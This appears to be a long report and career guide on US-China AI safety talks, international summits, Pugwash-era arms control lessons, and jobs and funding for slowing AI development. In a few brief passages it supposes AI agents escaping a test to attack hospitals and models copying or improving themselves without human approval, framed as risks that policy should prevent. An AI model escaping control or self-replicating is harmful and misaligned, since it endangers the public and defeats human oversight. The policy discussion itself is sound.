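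That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping declared that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official AI talks did not resume for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy head of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents it was causing.

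Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first exchange took place in September alongside trade negotiations, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

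A few days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council promised it "in November 2026".

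Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American plan in a speech on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

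The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals. Without a warning, officials in Washington might think the Chinese government had ordered the attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy cites this kind of misunderstanding as a main reason to keep talking. But the company could send its warning through Beijing and still keep training its next model.

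A channel is also useless if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Rules agreed in advance can make silence harder to excuse. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI could, for example, require notice when a model copies itself outside its developer's computers.

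Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the same summit Trump rejected global rules that could control or stifle AI, and notes that the Chinese account described no specific safety mechanism.

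Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 declaration well beyond nuclear weapons, but Yang and Wang do not mention it in their account. Outsiders cannot tell what each government has promised until both publish the same wording.

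By early December, neither government had published results from a November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the new talks began, the two countries' trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination on AI. They meet often and know each other, so the talks are less likely to lapse. But the arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs and chip sales, and a dispute over either could delay safety work. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

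### What Chinese officials and scientists say about limits

Chinese leaders often talk about controlling AI but rarely about slowing it. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can safely accelerate without reliable brakes. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards. Neither proposed a pause or a maximum size for training runs.

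The most detailed Chinese agenda for the talks comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short in September and that the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggests three:

- Define a major risk and a serious loss of control, since the two sides cannot coordinate while they mean different things by those words.
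- Decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it does not.
- Give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard.

The second item goes further than anything either government has announced, because it includes consequences for failing to report. None of the three items would limit development. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator also interviewed for the account, suggested that California could build trust with China first because Washington might move slowly. A state cannot make a treaty with another country, but its officials could share testing methods.

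Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri in a Chinese business magazine, comes closer to proposing a limit. Abiri welcomes the incident channel but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. China has had a rule of this kind since 2023, when it began requiring companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment deals largely with political content and doesn't stop a company from using a model internally.

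Some Chinese scientists have asked for much more. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Both are senior figures at Tsinghua and probably would not have signed if they expected the government to punish them. Their signatures show that a Chinese scientist can publicly support a ban, but they don't show whether Beijing would accept one.

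### Summits, calls and compacts

Other governments have tried to bring the two rivals into larger agreements. Britain hosted the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held later ones. Three new efforts followed in November 2026. France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact in a speech (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026).

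| Effort | Members | Content | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm; countries should cooperate on safety | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including one from China | Set risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot stay below them | None; each company sets its own thresholds |
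| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None; no deadlines or common risk limits |
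| Guterres's call, 23 November 2026 | Would be open to all UN members | A framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | A proposal |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November 2026 | Would cover the G20, including the US and China | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | A proposal; G20 agreements are usually political promises |

The strictest commitment in the table is the one companies made in Seoul, which could in principle stop a training run. The later summits had more supporters but focused less on dangerous models and more on economic benefits and access. The Paris Call focused on safety again, but without the United States, China, Google or Meta.

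Guterres has little time to pursue his own proposal, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. Governments can agree on a framework in little more than a year. They negotiated the UN climate convention between February 1991 and May 1992, but it set no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding cuts but took effect only in 2005, without the United States. An AI framework on that schedule would not lead to binding limits until the 2040s.

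Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, so Burnham's officials can draft texts and set the agenda. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump could refuse any wording that resembles global regulation. The plan could also delay a British law. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a domestic AI bill. Campaigners in Britain could ask him to set a date after which Parliament would go ahead with the bill even if countries had not agreed on principles.

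### How unofficial talks work

Officials find it hard to explore a compromise, because the other side may treat a question as an offer. In a Track 2 dialogue, experts and former officials from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. They usually agree not to report who said what. A participant can ask whether the other country might accept inspectors, and either government can disown the conversation. Afterwards the participants brief officials at home. If serving officials attend in a private capacity, diplomats call the meeting Track 1.5.

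One example is a dialogue on the digital economy run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth meeting, in October 2025, former officials, academics and business people spent four days in Beijing privately discussing subjects including semiconductors. They then published their points of agreement and the names of both delegations' members in the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The public text lets officials who did not attend see what respected people from both countries could accept.

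The best-known series about catastrophic risk is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its leading members include Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and specialists in law and public policy also attend. Between 2023 and 2025 they agreed on four statements:

| Meeting | Main points |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Register models above a capability threshold; developers should spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
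| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines", including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval and help |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for emergencies; require developers to show that their models are safe; fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Set red lines that outsiders can check; require safety evidence from developers before deployment |

The Beijing meeting was the clearest sign of official interest. Chinese government officials took part, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw their participation as tacit approval of the forum. Members also have direct access to governments. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments support. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, another participant, heads an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

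There is good evidence that governments heard the scientists, but little evidence that they changed any policy as a result. Chinese technical guidance published in September 2025 discusses the danger of losing control of AI. The dialogues had discussed it earlier, but so had the Bletchley Declaration and many research papers. The ban on unapproved self-improvement would be easier to trace to the dialogues, but neither the United States nor China has adopted it.

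From 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's security centre brought together experts to discuss AI in warfare, including the danger of letting it into nuclear command. In 2024, Biden and Xi declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts may have helped by showing each government that the other would accept such a statement. But the United States had already adopted the same principle for itself in 2022, so the declaration required no change in American policy.

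### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists to meet and discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 people from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The conferences continued, and some participants soon had influence at home. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended the Moscow conference at the end of 1960 and became President John F. Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

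The scientists' influence is easiest to trace in a proposal for detecting underground nuclear tests, which can look like earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismometers, known as black boxes, which a country could host without letting foreigners travel around it. By December, the Soviet government was offering to accept a few. The scientists very likely influenced the Soviet position, because the idea was unusual, they had put it in writing, and the offer came within three months.

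It still did not produce an agreement on underground tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted eight to ten and later seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had indicated that a few would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. The misunderstanding may have begun in an informal conversation. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between Khrushchev and Kennedy, found Khrushchev still angry about it in April 1963 and urged Kennedy to try a fresh approach. These informal contacts helped to repair the misunderstanding.

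The leaders then pursued a simpler ban. In June Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere if others also refrained, and in July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. They needed no black boxes, because each side could already detect tests in the air with its own instruments. Pugwash's best-documented contribution therefore concerned underground tests, which the treaty did not cover.

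Several things outside the scientists' control had made a treaty attractive. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk. Both countries had also just completed large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. Scientists had helped to explain fallout to the public and had kept attention on the subject during years of failed negotiations, but they could not make the decision themselves.

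The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout but didn't end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, but did nearly all of the later ones underground. Efforts to slow AI could have a similar result if governments banned activities they can easily see, such as very large training runs, and companies shifted to research that inspectors can't see.

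### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive material that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. In 1963 negotiators could therefore leave out underground tests, which were harder to detect, and still have an agreement that each country could check alone. Negotiators working on AI have no equally convenient way to limit an agreement to what each country can check alone, because a data centre training a model uses electricity and produces heat like any other data centre.

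Governments also owned the weapons they agreed not to test. They could keep their existing bombs, and nobody lost a profitable product. A limit on AI training would cost private companies money and could postpone medical and economic benefits. Many experts on frontier AI work for those companies or own their shares, which makes their advice easier to dismiss than the advice of the academic scientists at Pugwash.

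Eight years passed between Russell and Einstein's appeal and the treaty. Countries negotiating limits on AI might have much less time, and the technology would change during the talks. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

AI is easier to limit than nuclear weapons in a few respects. Very few factories can make advanced chips, while uranium is found in many countries. Heads of AI companies have publicly asked for restraint, which weapons makers did not do. Nuclear weapons were used in war before anybody proposed a treaty, whereas AI negotiators can still act before a comparable disaster.

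### Is a deal with China possible?

People who think no deal is possible point first to broken promises. In 1958 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in suspending nuclear tests while they negotiated. It secretly prepared a new series, resumed testing in September 1961 and set off dozens of explosions in about two months. It also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

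On this view, China has even more reason to cheat on AI because it is behind. A pause would hold back the leader most, and Chinese officials could prolong the talks while their companies caught up. They could also use the talks as leverage in other disputes. In July 2024 China suspended discussions on nuclear arms control to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI and warned in the same remarks that relations could suffer a serious setback if the United States mishandled Taiwan.

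Bessent shares part of this view. He describes some Chinese models as dangerous and says keeping the American lead is the best defence against them, but he supports the dialogue. Amodei's plan similarly calls for coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls.

The opposing argument is that both governments have reason to fear losing control of AI. The Chinese Communist Party has spent decades preventing any rival from gaining power over the country, and an AI that escaped human control could become one. American leaders also want to stay in charge. Neither government would benefit if the other lost control of an AI, because it could spread across borders. Rivals that distrust each other can share a fear like this, as the Americans and Soviets did. A cap on the most powerful models might also be a smaller sacrifice for China than it appears if, as Chan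 told Congress, its policymakers mainly want to spread AI through industry.

The Soviet examples are reasons to distrust unverified promises, as supporters of a deal already do, but they do not show that all agreements fail. The suspension of tests was informal, and the biological weapons ban had no inspectors. The Soviet Union did destroy its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 treaty, while American inspectors watched.

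Chinese officials have reasons to suspect stalling too. The United States is ahead, its president says he wants to stay ahead, and it tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. Chinese officials could see an American proposal to freeze AI development as a plan to preserve that lead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new chip controls and American politics could threaten the improvement in relations.

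Vague language makes both kinds of suspicion worse. In May the two governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu finds in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the White House used the phrase to present a set of practical deals, while Beijing used it to present a doctrine. The two governments could also mean different things by "human control". One might mean that an officer approves each attack, and the other might mean that the state can direct whatever its companies build.

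Stalling does little damage unless one side slows down while it waits. By December 2026 neither country had restricted its companies because of the talks, so China could not yet use them to catch up. The risk is greater under Lifland's plan, in which American companies would pause first to show that the United States was serious. Negotiators could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for results and giving the United States the right to resume. The United States could also offer a limit that starts on the same day in both countries.

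Trump was an obstacle in late 2026. Even in September he was reluctant to add safeguards that might lose the United States its lead, and in November he rejected global rules. No American government has formally offered China a verified limit on training, so nobody has tested whether China would refuse, and it is too strong to say that no deal is possible. Both governments fear losing control of AI, but so far that fear has produced only talks and an unfinished hotline, and it may be too weak to make either of them accept inspectors.

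China's promises would deserve more trust if it agreed to report specified kinds of incident within a fixed number of hours, and then reported one that embarrassed it. A visit by foreign specialists to one of its data centres would be even more informative. The same tests apply to the United States. If either country repeatedly refused such steps without making a counter-offer, it would look like stalling, though a refusal alone would not prove bad faith, since governments protect secrets for many reasons.

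Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that China may buy with a licence, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them as China tries to build its own industry. If he is right, an American offer to sell more chips may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Meters and location checks in American chips would also miss a growing share of China's computing power, so negotiators would need Chinese manufacturers to build equivalent features into their own chips.

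### Jobs, skills and languages

Only a few dozen people are likely to take part in the official talks. Diplomats lead the delegations, while engineers from agencies such as CAISI advise them on what a test can show. Lawyers draft the text, and intelligence analysts judge whether the other side could cheat. Many more people outside government help prepare for the talks, working at think tanks such as Brookings, university centres such as Tsinghua's, and organisers such as Concordia AI in Beijing and the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

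A good organiser of unofficial talks chooses participants who know the subject and whose calls officials will return. Before a meeting, the organiser's staff ask officials in each capital which questions they would like explored, then write a short paper for both delegations to criticise. After the meeting, they brief the same officials separately. Chinese participants often stay in close touch with their government, so they may speak less freely but report back more easily. An American professor may speak freely but have no contacts in the current administration.

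Mandarin is the most useful language for an American in this work, but negotiating takes more than conversational fluency. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. EconoTimes's report on Xi's remarks used "safety" in the headline and "security" in the text. An engineer might think Xi meant AI that behaves unexpectedly, while an intelligence officer might think he meant foreign hackers. A technical interpreter who notices the ambiguity can ask for a definition before the term goes into an agreement.

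Arms control experience helps because people who have it have seen how treaties fail. They know to ask who pays for inspectors, how long a host may delay them and what happens when an instrument breaks. Few of them know how companies train AI, and few AI engineers have read a treaty, so someone who learns enough about both to explain each field to the other will have a rare skill.

Many American government jobs in this field require a security clearance. Investigators ask about foreign contacts, money and travel, so frequent trips to China can delay approval but need not prevent it. Anyone who may want such a job should keep a record of foreign contacts from the start and answer every question honestly. People who already hold a clearance may need permission to attend an unofficial meeting. Chinese participants are also restricted in where they can travel and what they can share.

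Company researchers need legal advice before they attend unofficial talks, because explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen can break American export law even if no equipment changes hands. They can usually discuss published research and general ways to test a model safely. Explaining how to make a test harder to evade may also reveal how to improve the model, so organisers should decide before each session which technical details participants can discuss.

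The work requires patience, and its results are uncertain. A dialogue can run for years and then matter for only a few weeks, when leaders suddenly want an agreement and someone has a tested proposal ready. It can also become an annual social event for people who already agree. To guard against that, organisers can ask officials after each meeting which question they can now answer that they couldn't before.

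## Choosing a route and getting started

Very few people will take part in negotiations between the United States and China, but many could help prepare them, lobby a legislature or work inside a company. It is safer to choose a measure first and then look for a job that influences the people who can adopt it, because someone who starts with a job title may spend years influencing people who can't.

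### From a measure to a job

1. Choose one measure and write down which activity it would stop, and for how long.
2. Name the people who could adopt it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, a guide from a British career-advice non-profit, quotes an expert who wants advocates "laser focused on what specific action they want specific people to take".
3. List the routes that reach those people, including routes through the staff, voters or investors they listen to.
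4. Try two of the routes for a few weeks each before giving up a job or a degree.
5. Set a date, and a result that would count as failure by then.

| Measure | Who could adopt it | Routes that reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to one company's training run | Its chief executive | Safety and security jobs there, outside evaluation, pressure from senior staff |
| Waiting period or compute cap in one state | State legislators and the governor | Drafting, lobbying, constituents, elections |
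| The same across the United States | Congress and the president | The same, plus national campaigns |
| A limit shared with China | The two heads of government | Verification research, unofficial talks, jobs in the agencies that advise them |

For example, SB 27, the California bill for a waiting period, must pass the state senate by early June 2027 and the assembly by September, and then a new governor must sign it. Ordinary California laws take effect the following January, so the rule would begin in 2028, which may be too late on the AI Futures Project's timeline. Legislators could make it take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a supporter of the bill needs to find out early whether that is realistic. The supporter could reasonably count the effort as failed if the bill misses the June deadline or passes the senate with its exemption for smaller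 training runs intact.

A good test of whether the work suits someone includes its dull parts. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a PauseAI conference where volunteers did most of a campaigner's job in a few days. They made signs, trained as lobbyists, met politicians and protested. Election campaigns let volunteers phone voters or knock on doors. Someone considering research can write two pages for a legislator's aide and ask which sentence the aide would use. One expert told 80,000 Hours that newcomers to Washington should meet 50 people instead of writing 50 pages.

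A poor result may mean that the person is unsuited to the work or that the route is weak. Ten unanswered emails are little evidence of either. If ten politicians agree to meet and none wants a second conversation, the person should watch an experienced lobbyist hold similar meetings. If the lobbyist doesn't get second conversations either, the route is probably the problem.

### How much delay one person might buy

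Suppose a team of 20 raises the chance that a law passes by one percentage point, and the law would delay dangerous AI by 60 days. The expected delay is 0.01 × 60, or 0.6 days, which is about 43 minutes per person. All three inputs are invented. Changing them one at a time gives these results:

| Change | Team's expected delay | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 days | 43 minutes |
| The team adds 0.1 points | 0.06 days | 4 minutes |
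| The team adds 5 points | 3 days | 3.6 hours |
| The law buys 6 days | 0.06 days | 4 minutes |
| The law buys a year | 3.65 days | 4.4 hours |
| The team has 100 people | 0.6 days | 9 minutes |
| The team has 5 people | 0.6 days | 2.9 hours |

Each person gains about five seconds if every input takes its worst value and more than three and a half days, roughly 60,000 times as much, if every input takes its best.

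A ten-person evaluation team might have a 10% chance of persuading a company to delay a training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that such a delay gains 2 to 3 days. At 2.5 days, the team's expected gain is 0.25 days, or 36 minutes per person. The lobbyists seem to do better, but the evaluators would match them with a 12% chance. Nobody can estimate these chances that precisely, so this calculation can't show which job is better.

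It can show which improvements matter most. If an exemption cuts a law's effect from 60 days to 6, removing the exemption helps as much as making the team ten times as influential. One lawyer who drafts a good amendment might therefore add more than many extra lobbyists.

The per-person figure is an average, and a new recruit may add much less. If the team would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, the recruit adds about 4 minutes. This reduction is largest for popular jobs with many strong applicants, and smallest for someone who starts a project nobody else would have started.

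The calculation also leaves out harm. If the team's campaign has a 0.5% chance of provoking Congress to override another state's law that would have delayed AI development by 60 days, that cancels half the gain. 80,000 Hours warns of a more common harm, in which one badly run meeting makes a legislator's staff less willing to see other groups.

Indirect effects can also be positive. Someone judging the work of SB 1047's supporters after the veto would have concluded that it achieved nothing, yet 80,000 Hours finds that their coalition and policy work made the fast passage of SB 53 possible. But SB 53 has hardly slowed AI development, so even a long series of indirect effects can fail to cause any delay.

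Finally, if companies and governments wasted the time gained by a delay, people would wait longer for AI's benefits without being any safer. Someone who works for a delay therefore has a reason to care about how safety researchers and officials would use that time.

### Training programmes and open jobs

Fellowships are a common way into the field for people with no record in it. MATS trains AI safety researchers and also takes people interested in policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which also studies chip tracking, runs the *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. GovAI, a think tank, runs the *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* in Washington.

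| Programme | Dates in 2027 | Pay | Place and visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 19 January to 10 April | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Berkeley or London; helps with US visas |
| IAPS | 22 February to 14 May | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows; $3,000 more in Washington or London | Washington, London or remote; no work visas |
| GovAI | 18 January to 9 April | $21,000 | Washington; applicants need the right to work in the US |

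Applications for all three had closed by December 2026, and GovAI closed another Washington round on 22 November. People without a research background can also look for later rounds of GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, which welcomes applicants from communications and policy. The UK's AI Security Institute was one of the organisations that proposed projects for these fellows in summer 2026. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows and does not require technical knowledge or policy experience.

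MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers for summer 2026. Applicants could choose several tracks, and offers went to 17 of 445 in policy and strategy (3.8%), 20 of 373 in technical governance (5.4%) and 6 of 277 in compute infrastructure (2.2%). The number of applicants fell most at the second stage, where MATS used AI to score applications against fixed criteria and only 804 of 1,991 advanced. An applicant with an unusual background has good reason to explain how it fits the work, because the scoring for the largest track gave less credit for experience in distant fields.

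According to MATS, 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. However, people who can beat 17 other applicants to a place would often have found work without the programme. Many AI safety jobs also have nothing to do with slowing development, and some of the programme's mentors work at frontier companies.

The opportunities board of Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had 163 listings in AI safety and policy in April 2026. Only some of these were for jobs that aim directly at a slowdown. The board had 48 fellowships across all fields.

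ControlAI does have such jobs. In 2026 it advertised a post lobbying the US government at $90,000 to $160,000 a year, and its *Policy Advisor* is aimed at people such as former congressional staff, national security specialists and communicators. Its *Exceptional Talent, United States* offers $100,000 to more than $180,000 for jobs designed around the person. These jobs require no background in AI or policy, but ControlAI wants people who think prohibiting superintelligence is the most important challenge of our times. Someone who wants only a waiting period would be a poor match. Grassroots groups are less secure employers, as PauseAI UK's funding gap showed.

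### Who pays, and what they will pay for

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is one of the two funders that matter most to a newcomer with a plan. It distributes money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing* describes Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which helps people start AI safety organisations. A team with no results yet can ask for $200,000 to $2 million, and one with early results can ask for $2 million to $20 million. The gaps its staff most want to fill include independent checks on companies' safety claims and research on aligning far more powerful AI. That work could support a slowdown, but a group that wants to march for a pause would have to make a different case for funding.

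The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype. It gave away $34.33 million in 2025, about $29 million of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. SFF planned to give $14 million to $28 million in its main round for 2026. A round takes six to eight months, and SFF pays grants only after it ends, so someone with an idea in December 2026 might not receive a main-round grant until late 2027. The fund also makes faster "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval.

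Both American law and funders' rules limit political work. SFF requires non-profit applicants to be charities or to be hosted by one. An American charity with a budget of $500,000 can choose a formula that lets it spend up to $100,000 a year on lobbying, of which no more than $25,000 may go towards urging the public to contact legislators. ControlAI's American arm is a social welfare organisation, a kind of non-profit that may lobby without such a ceiling but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. British law differs, and 80,000 Hours advertised for a senior lawyer in autumn 2026 partly to find out how much policy work a British charity can take on.

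*Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*, a discussion thread on a forum for effective altruists, includes a complaint that funders routinely give tens of millions of dollars to fellowships and evaluators, while $10 million could pay 30 to 50 people to work directly on advocacy, communications or planning for threats. The complaint fits the figures above, since MATS trains about 120 people at a time for a field with few vacancies. But a funder can judge a fellowship by where its alumni work, whereas it may never learn whether 30 advocates changed a vote.

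### Why the published advice conflicts

Career advisers disagree about how quickly to move. In an earlier post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky advised people to build skills and wait for a job that was a very good fit instead of rushing into a mediocre one. In October 2025 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there was probably a way to use whatever skills people had. The field had grown in between, so he could have been right both times. But Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had also since joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

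80,000 Hours says in one article that many people could move into AI safety within three months, while its advocacy guide suggests that people without relevant experience spend about a year in a job such as legislative aide or press officer. The two timetables suit different people, but the choice also depends on when you expect the important decisions to be made. A year of preparation may end too late if AI matches the best researchers in 2027, but someone who shares Lambert's doubts about runaway self-improvement has time for it.

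People already inside the companies get conflicting advice too. Bengio tells those who put safety first to leave. Wiblin asked them in autumn 2026 to reassess their roles and move if they could do more elsewhere, which might mean another team at the same company. He thinks work that brings self-improving AI closer looks worse than it did before, and that staff have less and less time to organise. An employee who monitors training runs could follow Wiblin's advice by staying, but neither he nor Bengio would give much support to one who makes training more efficient.

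Every adviser has something at stake:

| Adviser | Advice | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Consider advocacy, and reassess jobs at AI companies | Relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, which also funds employers in the field |
| Karnofsky | Almost any skill can help | Works at Anthropic |
| Bengio | Leave the frontier companies | Needs staff for LawZero |
| PauseAI | Build a mass movement | Needs donations |

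Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a reference page of unclear authorship, attributes about 80% of the organisation's funding to Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In its own appeal, PauseAI calls funding its work one of the best-value contributions anyone can make to reducing AI risk. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but advice deserves more weight when it goes against the adviser's interest, as when Wiblin encourages people to reconsider jobs at Anthropic.

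80,000 Hours also reports a survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy as the area with the fewest resources relative to its importance. Their view is useful evidence, but it doesn't mean advocacy is the right choice for someone whose skills and temperament suit other work.

### Moves that close off others

The order of jobs matters because some moves are hard to reverse. According to 80,000 Hours, moving from government into advocacy is easier than moving from advocacy into government. Campaign groups want people who know how officials think, while government employers may worry that a campaigner has already made up their mind. For someone drawn to both, government is usually the better place to start.

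An arrest at a blockade can affect several routes. Applicants for an American security clearance have to report arrests from the previous seven years, and bar examiners and immigration officers ask similar questions. One minor offence often doesn't disqualify an applicant who reports it honestly, but it can add months of delay, and lying about it does more damage. People who may want a job in diplomacy or intelligence can avoid actions that risk arrest and still do nearly everything else a protest group needs.

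Public attacks on a company may end any chance of working there, and its staff may stop sharing information. A critic who sticks to evidence can still work for an evaluator or a legislator. Congressional offices read applicants' social media, so an insulting post may hurt an applicant's chances more than a harsh but accurate report.

American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, including the value of any shares they own in an AI company, unless an exemption applies. Officials who have to sell shares for this reason can often postpone the tax on the gain, but only if the government approves the arrangement before the sale. Advocates who own shares face no such law, but their opponents will mention the shares.

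Partisan work makes some jobs easier to get and others harder. Campaign experience is a qualification for many lobbying jobs, and congressional aides normally work for one party. But a partisan history can rule someone out of a post appointed by the other party's administration, and it makes a non-partisan group that hires them less credible when it claims to be neutral. A campaigner can reduce the damage by keeping friends in both parties and criticising their own side's weak bills.

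People move between routes. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and went on to lead a forecasting group, and Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR. According to IAPS, Yvette Bourcicot, once a senior civilian official in the US Army, used its fellowship to help implement state AI safety laws and bring people together on verification. Severin Field was an engineer at Intel and a MATS fellow before contributing to a report on democratic oversight of AI. Each of them brought knowledge from the old job that the new employer lacked.

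### Three first steps

A software engineer in Manchester has run cloud servers for eight years and wants a limit that binds both the United States and China. The engineer is unlikely to influence either president directly, but could help build the tools their negotiators would need to check data centres. Tom Milton, who heads the British hardware laboratory Amodo Design, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on verifying how AI chips are used, so one more would enlarge the field by about 2%. Amodo is testing a method that reruns a cluster's work on a separate server and compares the results, to check that the operator is running only the agreed model. Rounding complicates the comparison because it can make the same model give slightly different answers on different chips.

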